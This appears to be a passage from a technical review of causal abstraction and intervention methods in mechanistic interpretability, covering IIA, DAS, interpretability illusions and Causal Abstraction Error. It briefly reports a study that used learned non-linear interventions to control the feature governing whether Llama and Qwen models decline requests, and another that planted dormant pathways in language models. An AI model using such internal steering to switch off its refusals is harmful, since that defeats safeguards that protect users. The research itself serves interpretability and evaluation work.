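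In the model with 410 million parameters, the skill began to appear around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every step, including step 0. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy, as a useful measure should. But their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so they may also have learned some of the task. The results varied between training runs too. Of five further versions of this model, one never learned the task, and in another the researchers found no good map of any kind.

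The most informative experiment used networks whose algorithm was known in advance. Each input had three pairs of objects, and the answer was "yes" if the second pair matched and at least one of the other pairs did too. P, Q and R stand for "the first, second and third pair matches". One algorithm computes "P and Q" and "Q and R", then checks whether either is true. Another computes Q and "P or R", then checks whether both are true. The researchers trained one network to use the first algorithm and another to use the second, then tested both algorithms on both networks.

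| Algorithm the network learned | Map | IIA for "P and Q", "Q and R" | IIA for Q, "P or R" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "P and Q", "Q and R" | Linear | 1.00 | About 0.75 |
| "P and Q", "Q and R" | Non-linear | Close to 1.00 | Close to 1.00 |
| Q, "P or R" | Linear | About 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Q, "P or R" | Non-linear | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm both times, while flexible maps couldn't distinguish the two algorithms. This is strong evidence that some restriction is necessary, but weaker evidence that the restriction should be linearity, because the training had forced each variable into a chosen set of neurons, an arrangement that linear maps handle easily.

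### Two readings of a failure

One algorithm's IIA stayed around 50% (chance) with all three kinds of map, even the flexible ones. This algorithm solves the pair-comparison task by storing the identity of the first object as its only intermediate variable.

Sutter and colleagues think their reversible network was too small. When they trained it on 1.28 million swaps, its IIA was no higher than 0.55 even on those same swaps. With only 1,000 training swaps, it reached 0.99 on them. The layer does seem to preserve the first object's identity, but in a form that is hard to extract. Inputs that differ only in which objects they contain produce nearly identical states. In the first layer, the closest states with the same results on both comparisons were about 0.0006 apart, while the closest states that differed on at least one were about 0.011 apart.

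Geiger, Harding and Icard instead take the difficulty of learning such maps as a sign of how contrived the maps are. They point out that even a reversible network with many layers couldn't learn them, although the theorem guarantees that they exist. On this reading, the 50% reflects how the pair-comparison network works, whereas on the other reading it reflects the size of the map, and a larger map would raise it.

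The test with 1,000 swaps doesn't show which reading is right, since a map that has memorised its training examples may fail on any others. But we can't in general answer the theorem by saying that such maps are hard to learn, because the same kind of map was easy to learn for untrained Pythia models, where the match was just as contrived.

### Control without explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept both the theorem and the conclusion that its strange translations count as implementation, because these translations provide real control. For every change to the algorithm's variables, there is a change to the network that has the predicted effect, and changes to different variables don't interfere with each other. If explaining something means knowing what would make it come out differently, these translations provide everything an explanation needs. They compare the theorem to older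 results such as Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Those results also guarantee that some internal structure exists without restricting how it maps onto the parts.

Their test case is M*, the circuit with the idle variable D1. Its translation sets B1 equal to D1 and computes B2 from D1 and D2 together. This works in a run without interventions because D2 holds the whole answer, and the answer and the first comparison together determine the second.

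To set B1 to 0, the experimenter holds D1 at 0 and rewires D2 to be 1 when A3 and A4 differ, so that B2 still records whether the second pair matches. (Geiger, Harding and Icard describe holding D1 at 1, but that would set B1 to 1.)

| A3, A4 | New D2 | C in the circuit | B1, B2 | C in the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Different | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |

The match is perfect, but the experimenter had to install a separate comparison of the second pair, which the circuit never made. Geiger, Harding and Icard recognise that many people will deny that M* really makes the two comparisons. They attribute this intuition to a standard for good explanations, which they consider higher than the standard for implementation.

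In their view, explanations have to do more, because people rarely want to understand only a fixed list of inputs and outputs. People see a sample of a system's behaviour and want to know what it will do elsewhere or after more training, and most tasks have no complete list of cases. Suppose a child does the pair-comparison task with shapes and faces, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child judges each pair separately and then compares the two judgements, we should expect success with shapes and arrows too, since the only new step is judging whether two arrows match. If the child works like M*, with one step that takes in all four objects, we have no reason to expect this. The claim that the child judges each pair separately is therefore useful only if the part that represents "the second pair matches" also does so for arrows.

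This reply is consistent, but it greatly weakens the claim that a network implements an algorithm. In the look-up example, the experimenter controls the output only by working out the answer beforehand and writing it into u, which achieves no more than overwriting the output directly. If that counts as implementation, then saying that a network implements the algorithm no longer distinguishes it from other competent networks, and whether the algorithm is faithful depends almost entirely on generalisation.

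The concession also affects claims about what networks represent. Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that an internal state can get its meaning from its causal role. For example, B2 means "the second pair matches" because of what affects it and what it affects. If a suitable translation can find every role in every network, it can find every such meaning there too. They conclude that causal role alone isn't enough when the purpose is to explain behaviour on new inputs. Other philosophers would require the parts to be natural ones, or rely on a separate theory of meaning, but neither follows from control alone.

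### How new the inputs must be

Sutter and colleagues' own data show how testing for generalisation can help. In their main experiments with Pythia, no sentence appeared in both the training and the test data, but the same names did. When they tested on entirely different names, they could no longer match the algorithm to the untrained 410-million-parameter model, even with a complex map. In the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map reasonably well. The stricter test therefore separated a model that had the skill from one that didn't, without ruling out non-linear maps.

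But new inputs are not always a strict test. In the pair-comparison task, the objects were random vectors, so almost every test input was new, yet flexible maps still scored over 80% on random networks. They also matched the wrong algorithm to the networks with three pairs. Success on new examples from the same source only shows that a map hasn't memorised individual cases. Changing the names was a harder test because a map could no longer use facts it had learned about particular names.

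Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, provide evidence that causal variables help predict a language model's behavior on unfamiliar inputs. They tried to predict whether a model would answer correctly in tasks that involved manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. One of their methods checks whether the key variables of an algorithm are present when the model processes the input. Another bases its prediction on the values of those variables. Both worked well on familiar kinds of input, and on unfamiliar kinds they beat methods that used internal features without regard to their causal role.

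Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with the question of whether a price lies between two limits. Changing the currency to Turkish lira makes no difference to the comparison but might confuse a model. They explain that models tend to succeed when they fit the new input into an algorithm they already use. This supports their view that a good account of a network's algorithm should predict its behaviour. However, Huang and colleagues used only linear maps, so their results don't show that linear maps predict better than flexible ones.

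### Several algorithms for one network

Restricting the maps doesn't guarantee a unique answer, even if the restriction is much tighter than linearity. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* describes an exhaustive search of tiny networks that compute simple logical functions. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. An algorithm could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or by checking separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and accepting either.

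The researchers searched all groups of neurons, without rotating anything, for groups that matched the variables of two candidate algorithms. Both algorithms had perfect IIA, each in several different places. The opposite strategy starts by looking for a small part of the network that does the task alone. Several parts computed XOR perfectly, and each allowed more than one consistent interpretation of its neurons.

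A system naturally has many true descriptions, at different levels of detail or for different purposes. The researchers excluded such differences by fixing both the behaviour and the method of simplification. But XOR is an extreme case because it has only four inputs. There are just sixteen ways to choose a base and a source for swapping one variable, and a wrong hypothesis can easily pass sixteen tests. A task with more inputs allows more tests that could expose a wrong hypothesis, although a larger network also has more places where one might pass by chance.

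The same paper describes two possible responses. The first is to accept several explanations as long as each predicts behaviour or lets people control it, which is close to Geiger, Harding and Icard's position on implementation. In that case, saying that the network uses one algorithm can't rule out that it also uses the other. The second is to demand more than IIA, for instance by requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of test.

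Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks work in the same way without naming the algorithm either one uses. Their principle is that two interpretations are equivalent if exactly the same networks implement them. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't matter for the task, then check whether the network's internal states are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. The score, called congruity, is 0 if the network's own variants are always more similar and 1 if there is no difference on average.

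The researchers calibrated the score on six transformers they wrote by hand, so they knew which algorithm each one used. All six decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two count to find duplicates. The researchers made 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between variants of the same transformer, averaged 0.43 between different sorting methods, and was only 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the task with the two names, congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but 0.13 between the families. Earlier researchers had also found different circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia.

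A low score is useful evidence that two networks work differently, and a high score could allow researchers to study a small model in place of a large one. But the method requires knowing in advance which parts of a network don't matter. It also measures similarity by how well a linear map turns one network's states into the other's, so the score would presumably be too low if two networks represented the same variables in ways that only a nonlinear map could relate.

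### Is linearity a fact about networks?

If networks always stored their variables linearly, nobody would need flexible maps, and the theorem would have little practical importance. Geiger, Harding and Icard list successful linear searches for variables in arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, grammar and several other areas. They knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. But those studies assumed linearity, so they could hardly have found an exception.

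Papers also disagree about what would count as an exception. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (Kim, 2026) gives the days of the week as an example of a non-linear feature, since language models arrange them in a circle. Geiger, Harding and Icard class the same finding as a linear feature with more than one dimension. A circle lies in a flat plane, and a rotation can separate that plane from the rest of the layer, so DAS can replace Monday with Thursday by copying both coordinates. The circle is a problem only for methods that move a state along a single straight line.

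Small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, provide a clearer exception. In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained some to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a size along that direction. If a symbol occurs twice, both occurrences lie along the same line, so no rotation can give each position its own subspace. In another case, a language model trained on the board game Othello appeared to store the board non-linearly, until later researchers found a linear version by describing each piece as belonging to the current player or the opponent, instead of as black or white. Whether a variable is stored linearly can therefore depend on how the researcher defines it.

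Newer work has strengthened the case for non-linearity in large language models. According to *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), purely linear representations of concepts are often inadequate. The states that encode a quantity, such as the mean of the numbers a model predicts, can follow a strongly curved path even where a linear method can read that quantity locally. Extending this to ordinary language is difficult because most concepts don't vary along a scale as a mean does.

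Kim provides more direct evidence from interventions on a feature that affects whether Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B decline a request. A learned non-linear map could control this feature, while a linear map trained in the same way had very little effect. The non-linear map worked best in the middle layers and hardly at all in the early ones, which suggests that it wasn't so powerful that it would work at any layer.

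This may be the first good candidate for a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model, but the evidence isn't conclusive. Simpler linear methods can influence the same behaviour, so the models don't store everything relevant to it non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues' maps also succeeded where linear ones failed, including in networks with nothing to find. So a flexible map succeeding where a linear one fails isn't enough to establish that a variable is non-linear. The flexible map should also fail on a network with random weights, and on an algorithm that the network is known not to use.

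There is a reason to prefer linear maps even if not all variables are stored linearly. Most layers of a network begin by computing weighted sums of the previous layer's values, so the next layer can use a linearly stored variable immediately. A linear map that finds such a variable does little that the network couldn't do itself in one step, while a ten-layer map may do much more. On this view, requiring linearity limits how much of the computation the map may perform. The limit is crude, because a network with many layers left can extract variables that a rotation can't.

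Researchers had the same argument about probes, small models trained to predict a variable from a network's internal states. A powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network encodes. Some researchers proposed testing whether the probe could learn arbitrary labels equally well, and others proposed weighing its accuracy against its complexity, but none of the proposals settled the argument. Sutter and colleagues expect the choice of map to need similar case-by-case judgement.

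The evidence so far suggests that some networks represent some variables linearly, but that assuming linearity in general is a convenience. Linear maps are a sensible default because they have distinguished between algorithms that flexible maps confused. However, a linear search can miss an algorithm that the network implements nonlinearly. A flexible search's success is informative only to the extent that the search could have failed.

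## Which interventions and which left-out parts must be tested

After choosing a kind of map, a researcher still has to decide which values to set and which parts of the system to set them in. Interchange interventions copy values from real runs, but a researcher could also set a part to a value that no input produces. The interventions could cover only the parts that the high-level model includes, or also those it leaves out.

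Most explanations are about what a system does when nobody interferes with it, which is a reason to use only natural states. An unnatural state may trigger behaviour that plays no role in ordinary runs, and a result that depends on such behaviour is poor evidence about those runs. But a causal model also has implications for states that don't normally occur, and someone who wants to edit a network or use it on unfamiliar inputs needs those implications to be true as well.

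People disagree about whether the left-out parts must be tested, for similar reasons. The argument against testing them is that most of a large network is probably irrelevant to any one task, and disturbing it at random creates unnatural states. But an explanation that uses a few hundred neurons also implies that the millions of others make no difference, which is a strong causal claim that swapping the states of those few hundred doesn't test.

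### Natural values in unnatural combinations

Copying values from real runs doesn't guarantee a natural state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves this with an example. Suppose a layer has two neurons and its natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the edge. Taking the first neuron's value from (1, 0) and the second's from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre, so it is outside the disc. With enough swaps, this happens for almost any shape of natural region, except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

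The same paper found that DAS and two other common methods moved language models' internal states away from their natural distribution. Some published experiments make much larger changes, multiplying internal values by up to 15.

Many unnatural states are harmless. If the next layer computes Wh from the state h, and Wv = 0 for some change v, then W(h + v) = Wh and the change has no effect. Other states are "pernicious" because they activate pathways that natural inputs never use. The network may then give the predicted answer through those pathways, or change its behaviour in a way that the experiment doesn't measure. Whether a state is harmful depends on the claim being tested. A change that later layers cancel out matters for a claim about the layers in between, but not for one about the network's output.

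### The interpretability illusion

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe a case in which swapping a subspace changes a network's behaviour by activating a dormant pathway. They call this an interpretability illusion, and two neurons are enough to show how it works.

The first neuron is 1 if the input has some feature and −1 if it doesn't, but nothing in the network uses this neuron. The second neuron is always 0, but later layers would respond if it changed. Let the base state be (1, 0) and the source state (−1, 0). Swapping either neuron has no effect, because nothing uses the first and the second is 0 in both states.

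Swapping along the diagonal between the two neurons replaces the sum of their values with the source's sum and keeps the base's difference. The source's sum is −1 and the base's difference is 1, so the new state is (0, −1). The second neuron now has a value it never takes in ordinary runs, and this changes what the later layers compute. If we exchange base and source, the second neuron becomes 1 instead. The output therefore follows the source's feature, as it would if the diagonal carried the feature to the output, even though neither neuron does so in ordinary runs.

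Makelov and colleagues build this pair into a small network that copies its input. For an input x, its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the signal travels through the third unit. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, swapping the third unit changes the output to 5, as expected. Swapping the component along the diagonal of the first two units instead gives the hidden state (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

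They then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on the two-name task, where the giver's name appears twice and the model should answer with the other name. Earlier researchers had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to choose a name. The block of neurons in layer 8 contributes almost nothing.

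Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for this signal in that block's neurons and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100% removes the preference on average, and a larger one reverses it.

| What they swapped | Neurons in the layer 8 block | Residual stream after layer 8 |
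|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 47% | 141% |
| Only the part of it that the relevant later components read | 14% | 128% |
| The entire state | −8% | 124% |

In the residual stream, all three swaps have similar effects. In the block, swapping one direction has a large effect, but swapping the entire state that contains it has almost none. Most of the direction's effect also depends on a component that doesn't change the block's output. Such components are easy to find because the block passes 3,072 neuron values through a matrix with only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions don't affect the output. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

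They found the same pattern in a larger model, GPT2-XL, when they changed its answer for the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. This may explain why a popular method for editing facts, which changes the weights of a single layer, works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. The edit may create a new pathway instead of altering a stored fact.

### Discoveries or illusions?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think a direction that controls behaviour is a discovery about how the network represents things. The test for illusions removes the component of a direction that the rest of the network does not use, then checks whether the effect survives. Wu and colleagues argue that this test would reject even good explanations.

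They apply it to the third unit of the small network, which everyone accepts as the real route. The unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output ignores, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which the output reads. By their calculation, swapping along (0, 0.4, 0.2) raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so 80% of the effect is lost.

This calculation is misleading because a swap along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. Rescaling the vector to length 1 removes the loss. The hidden state becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the real route passes the test. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues rescale such vectors, but they wrongly say that rescaling would make the loss larger.

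Unfortunately, the diagonal gives the same result. This network's output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer, so removing the component that doesn't affect the output and rescaling the rest turns every direction that does affect it into that one. The test therefore can't distinguish the real route from the false one in the small network. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the block's output has 768 dimensions.

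Wu and colleagues argue more convincingly from geometry. The directions along which states vary across inputs need not avoid the directions that later layers ignore, so a good representation can have a component that those layers do not read. Makelov and colleagues also concede that the labels in their small network are artificial, because rotating its hidden layer makes the diagonal play the role of the third unit. They reply that redescribing GPT-2 in a similar way would require mixing the block's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate components.

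The block might also contain two real routes that carry the signal and normally cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible because they expect such directions in every block between two communicating parts of a model.

Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments. Swapping the direction in GPT-2's block changed the answer only 4.2% of the time, although the model gets 91.6% of the sentences right. They interpret this low interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) as a failure to find anything. They add that the preference measure can exaggerate the effect of a swap, since a fall in the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50% in the model's preference for that name.

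That objection doesn't apply well to this model, which on average prefers the correct name by about 33 to 1. Reducing the log-odds by 47% lowers that to between 6 and 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues point out that several components usually share a signal, and three components this strong would together reverse the answer. The criticism of the Eiffel Tower experiment is stronger, because the experiment trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Success on that test matches a trivial high-level model that returns the source's answer, and the direction would probably not work for other facts.

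The two groups agree about where GPT-2 carries the signal. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the block. They disagree about what a successful swap establishes. The small network shows that a successful swap along one direction doesn't establish whether a network uses the variable in ordinary runs. Swapping the entire part as well is an easy extra check. If that has no effect, the researcher shouldn't conclude that the part normally carries the variable.

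### How often swaps succeed by the wrong route

Measuring how common such cases are requires knowing which swaps work for the right reason. To find out, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stay inactive on every test sentence, so the models behave as before, but they can activate when an intervention pushes later layers out of their natural range. Switching the pathways off shows whether a successful intervention depended on them. The study covered about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing between "he" and "she" and making verbs agree with their subjects.

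Distrusting swaps that produce a state far from any natural one did not work as a safeguard. In all four models tested on the pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural state was worse than guessing at separating genuine successes from successes through a planted pathway, because the latter tended to be closer to natural states.

Looking at later layers worked better. Liu and Chen limited each later neuron to the range of values it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. When the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, this score was higher for a wrong-route success than for a genuine one in 82–100% of comparisons. When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural, the figure fell to 39–70% in the three larger models (chance is 50%). A more elaborate version helped in some models but not all.

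DAS was especially likely to use the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when the pathways could be detected from individual neurons, they accounted for most of the decision in 81–100% of DAS's successes. This makes sense because DAS optimizes a direction to produce the right answer, whichever pathway it uses.

The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. In GPT-2 and two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful interventions on the verb task did, but only when DAS was barred from using the genuine direction. The check can't detect pathways that keep every neuron in range, so these figures may be too low.

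Even a swap that activates no hidden pathway can be hard to interpret, because the effect that researchers attribute to one component also includes its interactions with others (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*).

### A bystander in place of the cause

Conversely, a wrong explanation can pass a test restricted to ordinary inputs because those inputs vary too little. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes such a case.

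The low-level model has two inputs, X1 and X2. An intermediate variable X3 copies X1, and the output X5 copies X3. X2 has no effect on the output. The two inputs are always equal, so either both are 0 or both are 1. The high-level model is a chain in which Y2 copies Y1 and Y3 copies Y2. The state map correctly takes Y2 from X3 and Y3 from X5, but it takes Y1 from X2 instead of X1, the input that causes the output.

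The test intervenes only on the intermediate variable. With the input 0, 0, holding X3 at 1 makes the output 1, and the state map returns Y1 = 0, Y2 = 1 and Y3 = 1. Holding Y2 at 1 in the high-level model gives the same state. The other interventions match too, so the high-level model passes, even though it implies that X2 causes the output. The mistake appears only with an input such as 1, 0. The output is then 1, but the high-level model predicts 0 because Y1 is 0. According to the post, the formal definition that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use has the same weakness.

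One commenter proposed attaching the condition "X1 = X2" to the explanation, since an explanation can be useful even if it holds only for typical inputs. The post's author replied that the condition would guarantee correct predictions but would not make the explanation a good account of the mechanism. The reply seems right, because someone who used the explanation to decide which input to change would choose X2, and changing X2 would not affect the output.

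*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) gives a practical way to find such conditions. It sorts inputs into a region where swaps behave as the high-level model predicts and a region where they don't, then looks for what distinguishes the two. This can reveal a variable that the high-level model lacks. It can't help with the puzzle, though, because all the available inputs are in the first region.

Another commenter observed that for any finite set of inputs, some system fits the explanation on all of them but fails to fit it on another input. The author agreed that some assumption has to exclude such systems, and suggested that interpretability researchers think harder about which assumptions would justify their methods.

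A more direct repair is to intervene on the first variable as well. If X1 is 0 and an experimenter holds X2 at 1, the output stays at 0, while the high-level model predicts 1. Changing X1, which the map leaves out, also exposes the mistake. But both interventions produce a combination of inputs that never occurs naturally. Anyone who accepts only natural states has to treat the two inputs as a single variable and can't ask which one is the cause. This is a good reason not to rule out unnatural interventions altogether.

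### Testing the variables that the model leaves out

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, which Maxime Méloux, Tiago Pimentel, François Portet and Maxime Peyrard published in July 2026, proposes a score that tests left-out variables directly. The Causal Abstraction Error (CAE) measures how far apart the two routes around the square end up on average:

CAE = average over i of D(τ(Run(Lᵢ)), Run(H_ω(i))).

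Here i is a randomly chosen intervention and D is a measure of difference, such as squared error. If the low-level model involves chance, either the average also covers its exogenous settings or D compares two distributions. Other researchers have used the worst case instead of the average. Unlike IIA, CAE can compare intermediate variables as well as outputs.

Interventions can be chosen top-down or bottom-up. The top-down method picks some high-level variables and random values for them, then picks a low-level state that the state map maps to those values. The bottom-up method picks random low-level values and maps them up. Neither method has to use values from real runs.

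To test unmapped variables, the experimenter overwrites them with noise in some trials. A yes-or-no variable gets a random value, a whole number changes by at most 1, and a continuous variable gets random noise. The high-level model receives no matching intervention, because it treats these variables as irrelevant. Any effect on the result therefore counts as error.

One of the paper's examples shows why this matters. The high-level model is a chain in which M copies X and Y copies M. The low-level model has matching variables x, m and y, plus two unmapped variables, a and b. In the correct version, y copies m. The faulty version has a hidden XOR leak, so y is 1 if m is 1 or if exactly one of a and b is 1 (a XOR b).

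| m | a, b | y in the faulty system | Y in the high-level model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |

In ordinary runs a and b stay at 0, so no intervention on x or m can reveal the leak. Changing a and b together doesn't reveal it either, because they still match. Even changing one of them has no effect when m is 1, because y is already 1. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes this last problem more generally. When several causes are each enough to produce an effect, a test that changes one of them can fail to show that it is a cause. If an experimenter sets m, a and b at random, each trial has a one in four chance of exposing the leak, so the chance that ten trials all miss it is about 6%.

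It is debatable whether the leak makes the high-level model wrong, because the leak never affects an ordinary run. The dormant pathway in GPT-2 was similar, but activating it made a false hypothesis look true, whereas activating the leak makes the high-level model fail even though it is right about every ordinary run. The failure is a false alarm for someone who only wants to know how the system normally works, but a useful warning for someone who plans to modify the system, because a change elsewhere could give a and b different values.

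A compromise is to replace unmapped variables only with values from other real runs, as causal scrubbing does. This will never find the leak if a and b are 0 on every input. But if they vary across inputs and always match within a run, drawing them from different inputs will make them differ.

Some left-out variables should affect the output. In the network that compares two pairs, the high-level model omits the second hidden layer, but the first layer's results reach the output only through that layer. Random noise in it would corrupt the output even though the high-level model is correct. Méloux and colleagues let the modeller declare such variables "internal" and exempt them from the test, as they do for the inner wires of their circuits. The exemption is necessary, but a modeller could also use it to hide an influence that the high-level model misses. A stricter test would replace the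 internal variables' values with those from another run in which the mapped variables have the same values. This should not change the output of the pair-comparison network, because on 0/1 inputs the two comparisons completely determine the second layer's values.

### Ten systems with known explanations

To find out which scores can be trusted, Méloux and colleagues assembled ten kinds of simulated system for which experts agree on a high-level explanation. They wrote each state map by hand, then made broken versions by changing the system, the explanation or the map. The table shows six of the ten kinds.

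| System | Low-level model | High-level model | Example of a deliberate fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 128 interacting particles | The ideal gas law | A density too high for the law |
| Predators and prey | Individual animals | Two equations for the populations | Prey that reproduce 1.5 times too fast in the equations |
| Transistor circuit | Voltages | Logic gates | OR instead of XOR |
| 6502 processor | Transistors as switches | The processor's instructions | One bit of a register stuck at 0 |
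| Compiled transformer | The network's states | A program that ranks numbers | Ranks in reverse order |
| Gene network | Six cells of a fly embryo | A signal in one cell switches on a gene in its neighbours | A map to cells that aren't neighbours |

The other four are heat flow in one and two dimensions, a magnet and a circuit that adds two numbers. The 6502, a microprocessor from the 1970s, appears at three levels of detail. Processors are a natural choice because in 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor and failed to recover its organisation.

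The researchers tried over thirty scores. Some compare only the outputs of the two models, others compare how sensitive the outputs are to each input or what information the internal states contain, and the rest compare the effects of interventions. A score had to be at most 0.10 for a correct explanation and at least 0.15 for a broken one. Scores based on causal abstraction separated the two groups best and applied to the most systems. Many of the others worked only for some kinds of system, gave high error to correct explanations, or missed broken ones.

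The ideal gas law's error (CAE) also rose steadily with density, from about 0.02 for a thin gas at a suitable temperature to close to 1 once the particles were crowded enough to interact all the time.

A harder test used six small systems, each with a fault that ordinary observation can't reveal.

| Fault | IIA | CAE without the test of unmapped variables | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A left-out resource affects the number of prey | Missed | Missed | Caught |
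| The hidden XOR leak | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| A wrong intermediate value, which the next rule cancels out | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| A link from the intermediate variable to the output that doesn't exist | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| A wrong rule for a value that no input produces | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| No link from the intermediate variable to the output, although one exists | Missed | Caught | Caught |

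No score outside the causal abstraction family detected all six faults. The first two rows are the clearest evidence that unmapped variables need their own test, since nothing else in CAE detects the faults in those rows.

The third row is more debatable. The system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3, while the explanation has m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3. Both give z = 2x + 3. But with m held at 6, the system gives 9 and the explanation gives 7. An interchange intervention sets m in each model to the value that model computes for the source input, so the outputs always agree. The explanation would be correct if the state map multiplied the system's m by 1.5. The error is in the map's units, and for many purposes IIA should not penalize it.

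IIA's published results in the last two rows are the reverse of what one would expect, perhaps because of noise or the way the researchers implemented the score. In the fifth system, the intermediate variable is only ever 0 or 2, and the two rules differ only at 1, so copying values from real runs should miss the fault. In the sixth, copying the intermediate value changes the system's output but not the explanation's, so IIA should catch the fault. IIA's total would be two out of six either way.

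The fifth system also shows a drawback of testing unmapped variables. The added noise sometimes pushed the correct system into states it never normally reaches, which raised its error too. Full CAE therefore needed more interventions than the version without the test to distinguish the correct explanation from the broken one.

### How many interventions are enough

For most systems, about 30 random interventions were enough to detect a broken explanation almost every time. The gas needed more because its measurements are noisy. Thirty is far fewer than the thousands of swaps in typical DAS experiments, but the number needed depends on how often an intervention reveals the fault.

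Méloux and colleagues demonstrated this with transformers compiled from a program that ranks the numbers in a list. Their faulty explanation was wrong only when the first number was the smallest, which happens in one of every ℓ lists of length ℓ. The number of interventions needed for a 95% chance of detecting the error grew in proportion to ℓ and did not depend on the network's size.

If a fault appears in a fraction p of interventions, it takes about 3/p random interventions to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Thirty are enough for faults that affect about one intervention in ten. A fault that affects one in a thousand takes about 3,000, and one that needs a very specific combination of values might not appear in any practical number of random trials. The researchers also compared each broken explanation's scores with those of a correct one. Someone with a single doubtful explanation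 of a trained network can't make that comparison.

The evidence for testing unmapped variables is narrower than the headline result suggests. Most of the ten main systems have no unmapped variables after the exemptions, so the full CAE and the simpler version are identical there. One appendix lists the adding circuit and the gene network as exceptions, but according to another, the adding circuit has none either. The case for testing therefore depends mainly on the two small systems with a hidden resource and a hidden leak, which the researchers designed to need the test.

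All the high-level models in the benchmark are deterministic, so the results don't show how well CAE would work for an explanation that involves chance, especially for questions about what would have happened on a particular occasion. To answer those questions, the experimenter would also have to specify which exogenous settings correspond at the two levels.

The hand-written maps are a larger limitation. CAE scores a map that somebody supplies, and in a trained network finding the map is most of the work. The only neural networks in the benchmark were compiled from a known program. Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge, citing Sutter and colleagues' theorem, that a contrived map can pass. The look-up network that never compares its inputs would get a CAE of 0 with its tailor-made translation, which gives every combination of values the right output and leaves no variable unmapped.

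## How much error a faithful abstraction can contain

Few high-level models match a real system exactly. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) uses a model of El Niño as an example. In 2016, Krzysztof Chalupka and colleagues used wind speeds and sea surface temperatures at many points in the equatorial Pacific to learn a model with only two variables, one for the wind and one for the temperatures. One value of the temperature variable corresponded to El Niño. The model predicted the effect of the wind only approximately, so it does not satisfy any definition that requires the two routes around the square to end at the same state.

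Beckers and colleagues measure how far apart the two routes end:

d_τ(L, H) = min over τ_U of [ max over u and i of d( τ(L(u, i)), H(τ_U(u), ω(i)) ) ].

Here u is a setting of the low-level exogenous variables, i is an allowed intervention, and d is a distance between high-level states. The maximum is the largest mismatch over all settings and allowed interventions. The minimum means that the modeller may match the exogenous settings of the two models in the way that makes this mismatch smallest. H is an α-approximate abstraction of L if the result is at most α. When α is 0, this is the τ-abstraction that Beckers and Halpern defined earlier.

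The modeller chooses the distance d to suit the application. A researcher who isn't interested in one of the variables can give it a weight of zero, so that errors in it don't count. A value of α therefore means little unless the reader knows which distance it refers to.

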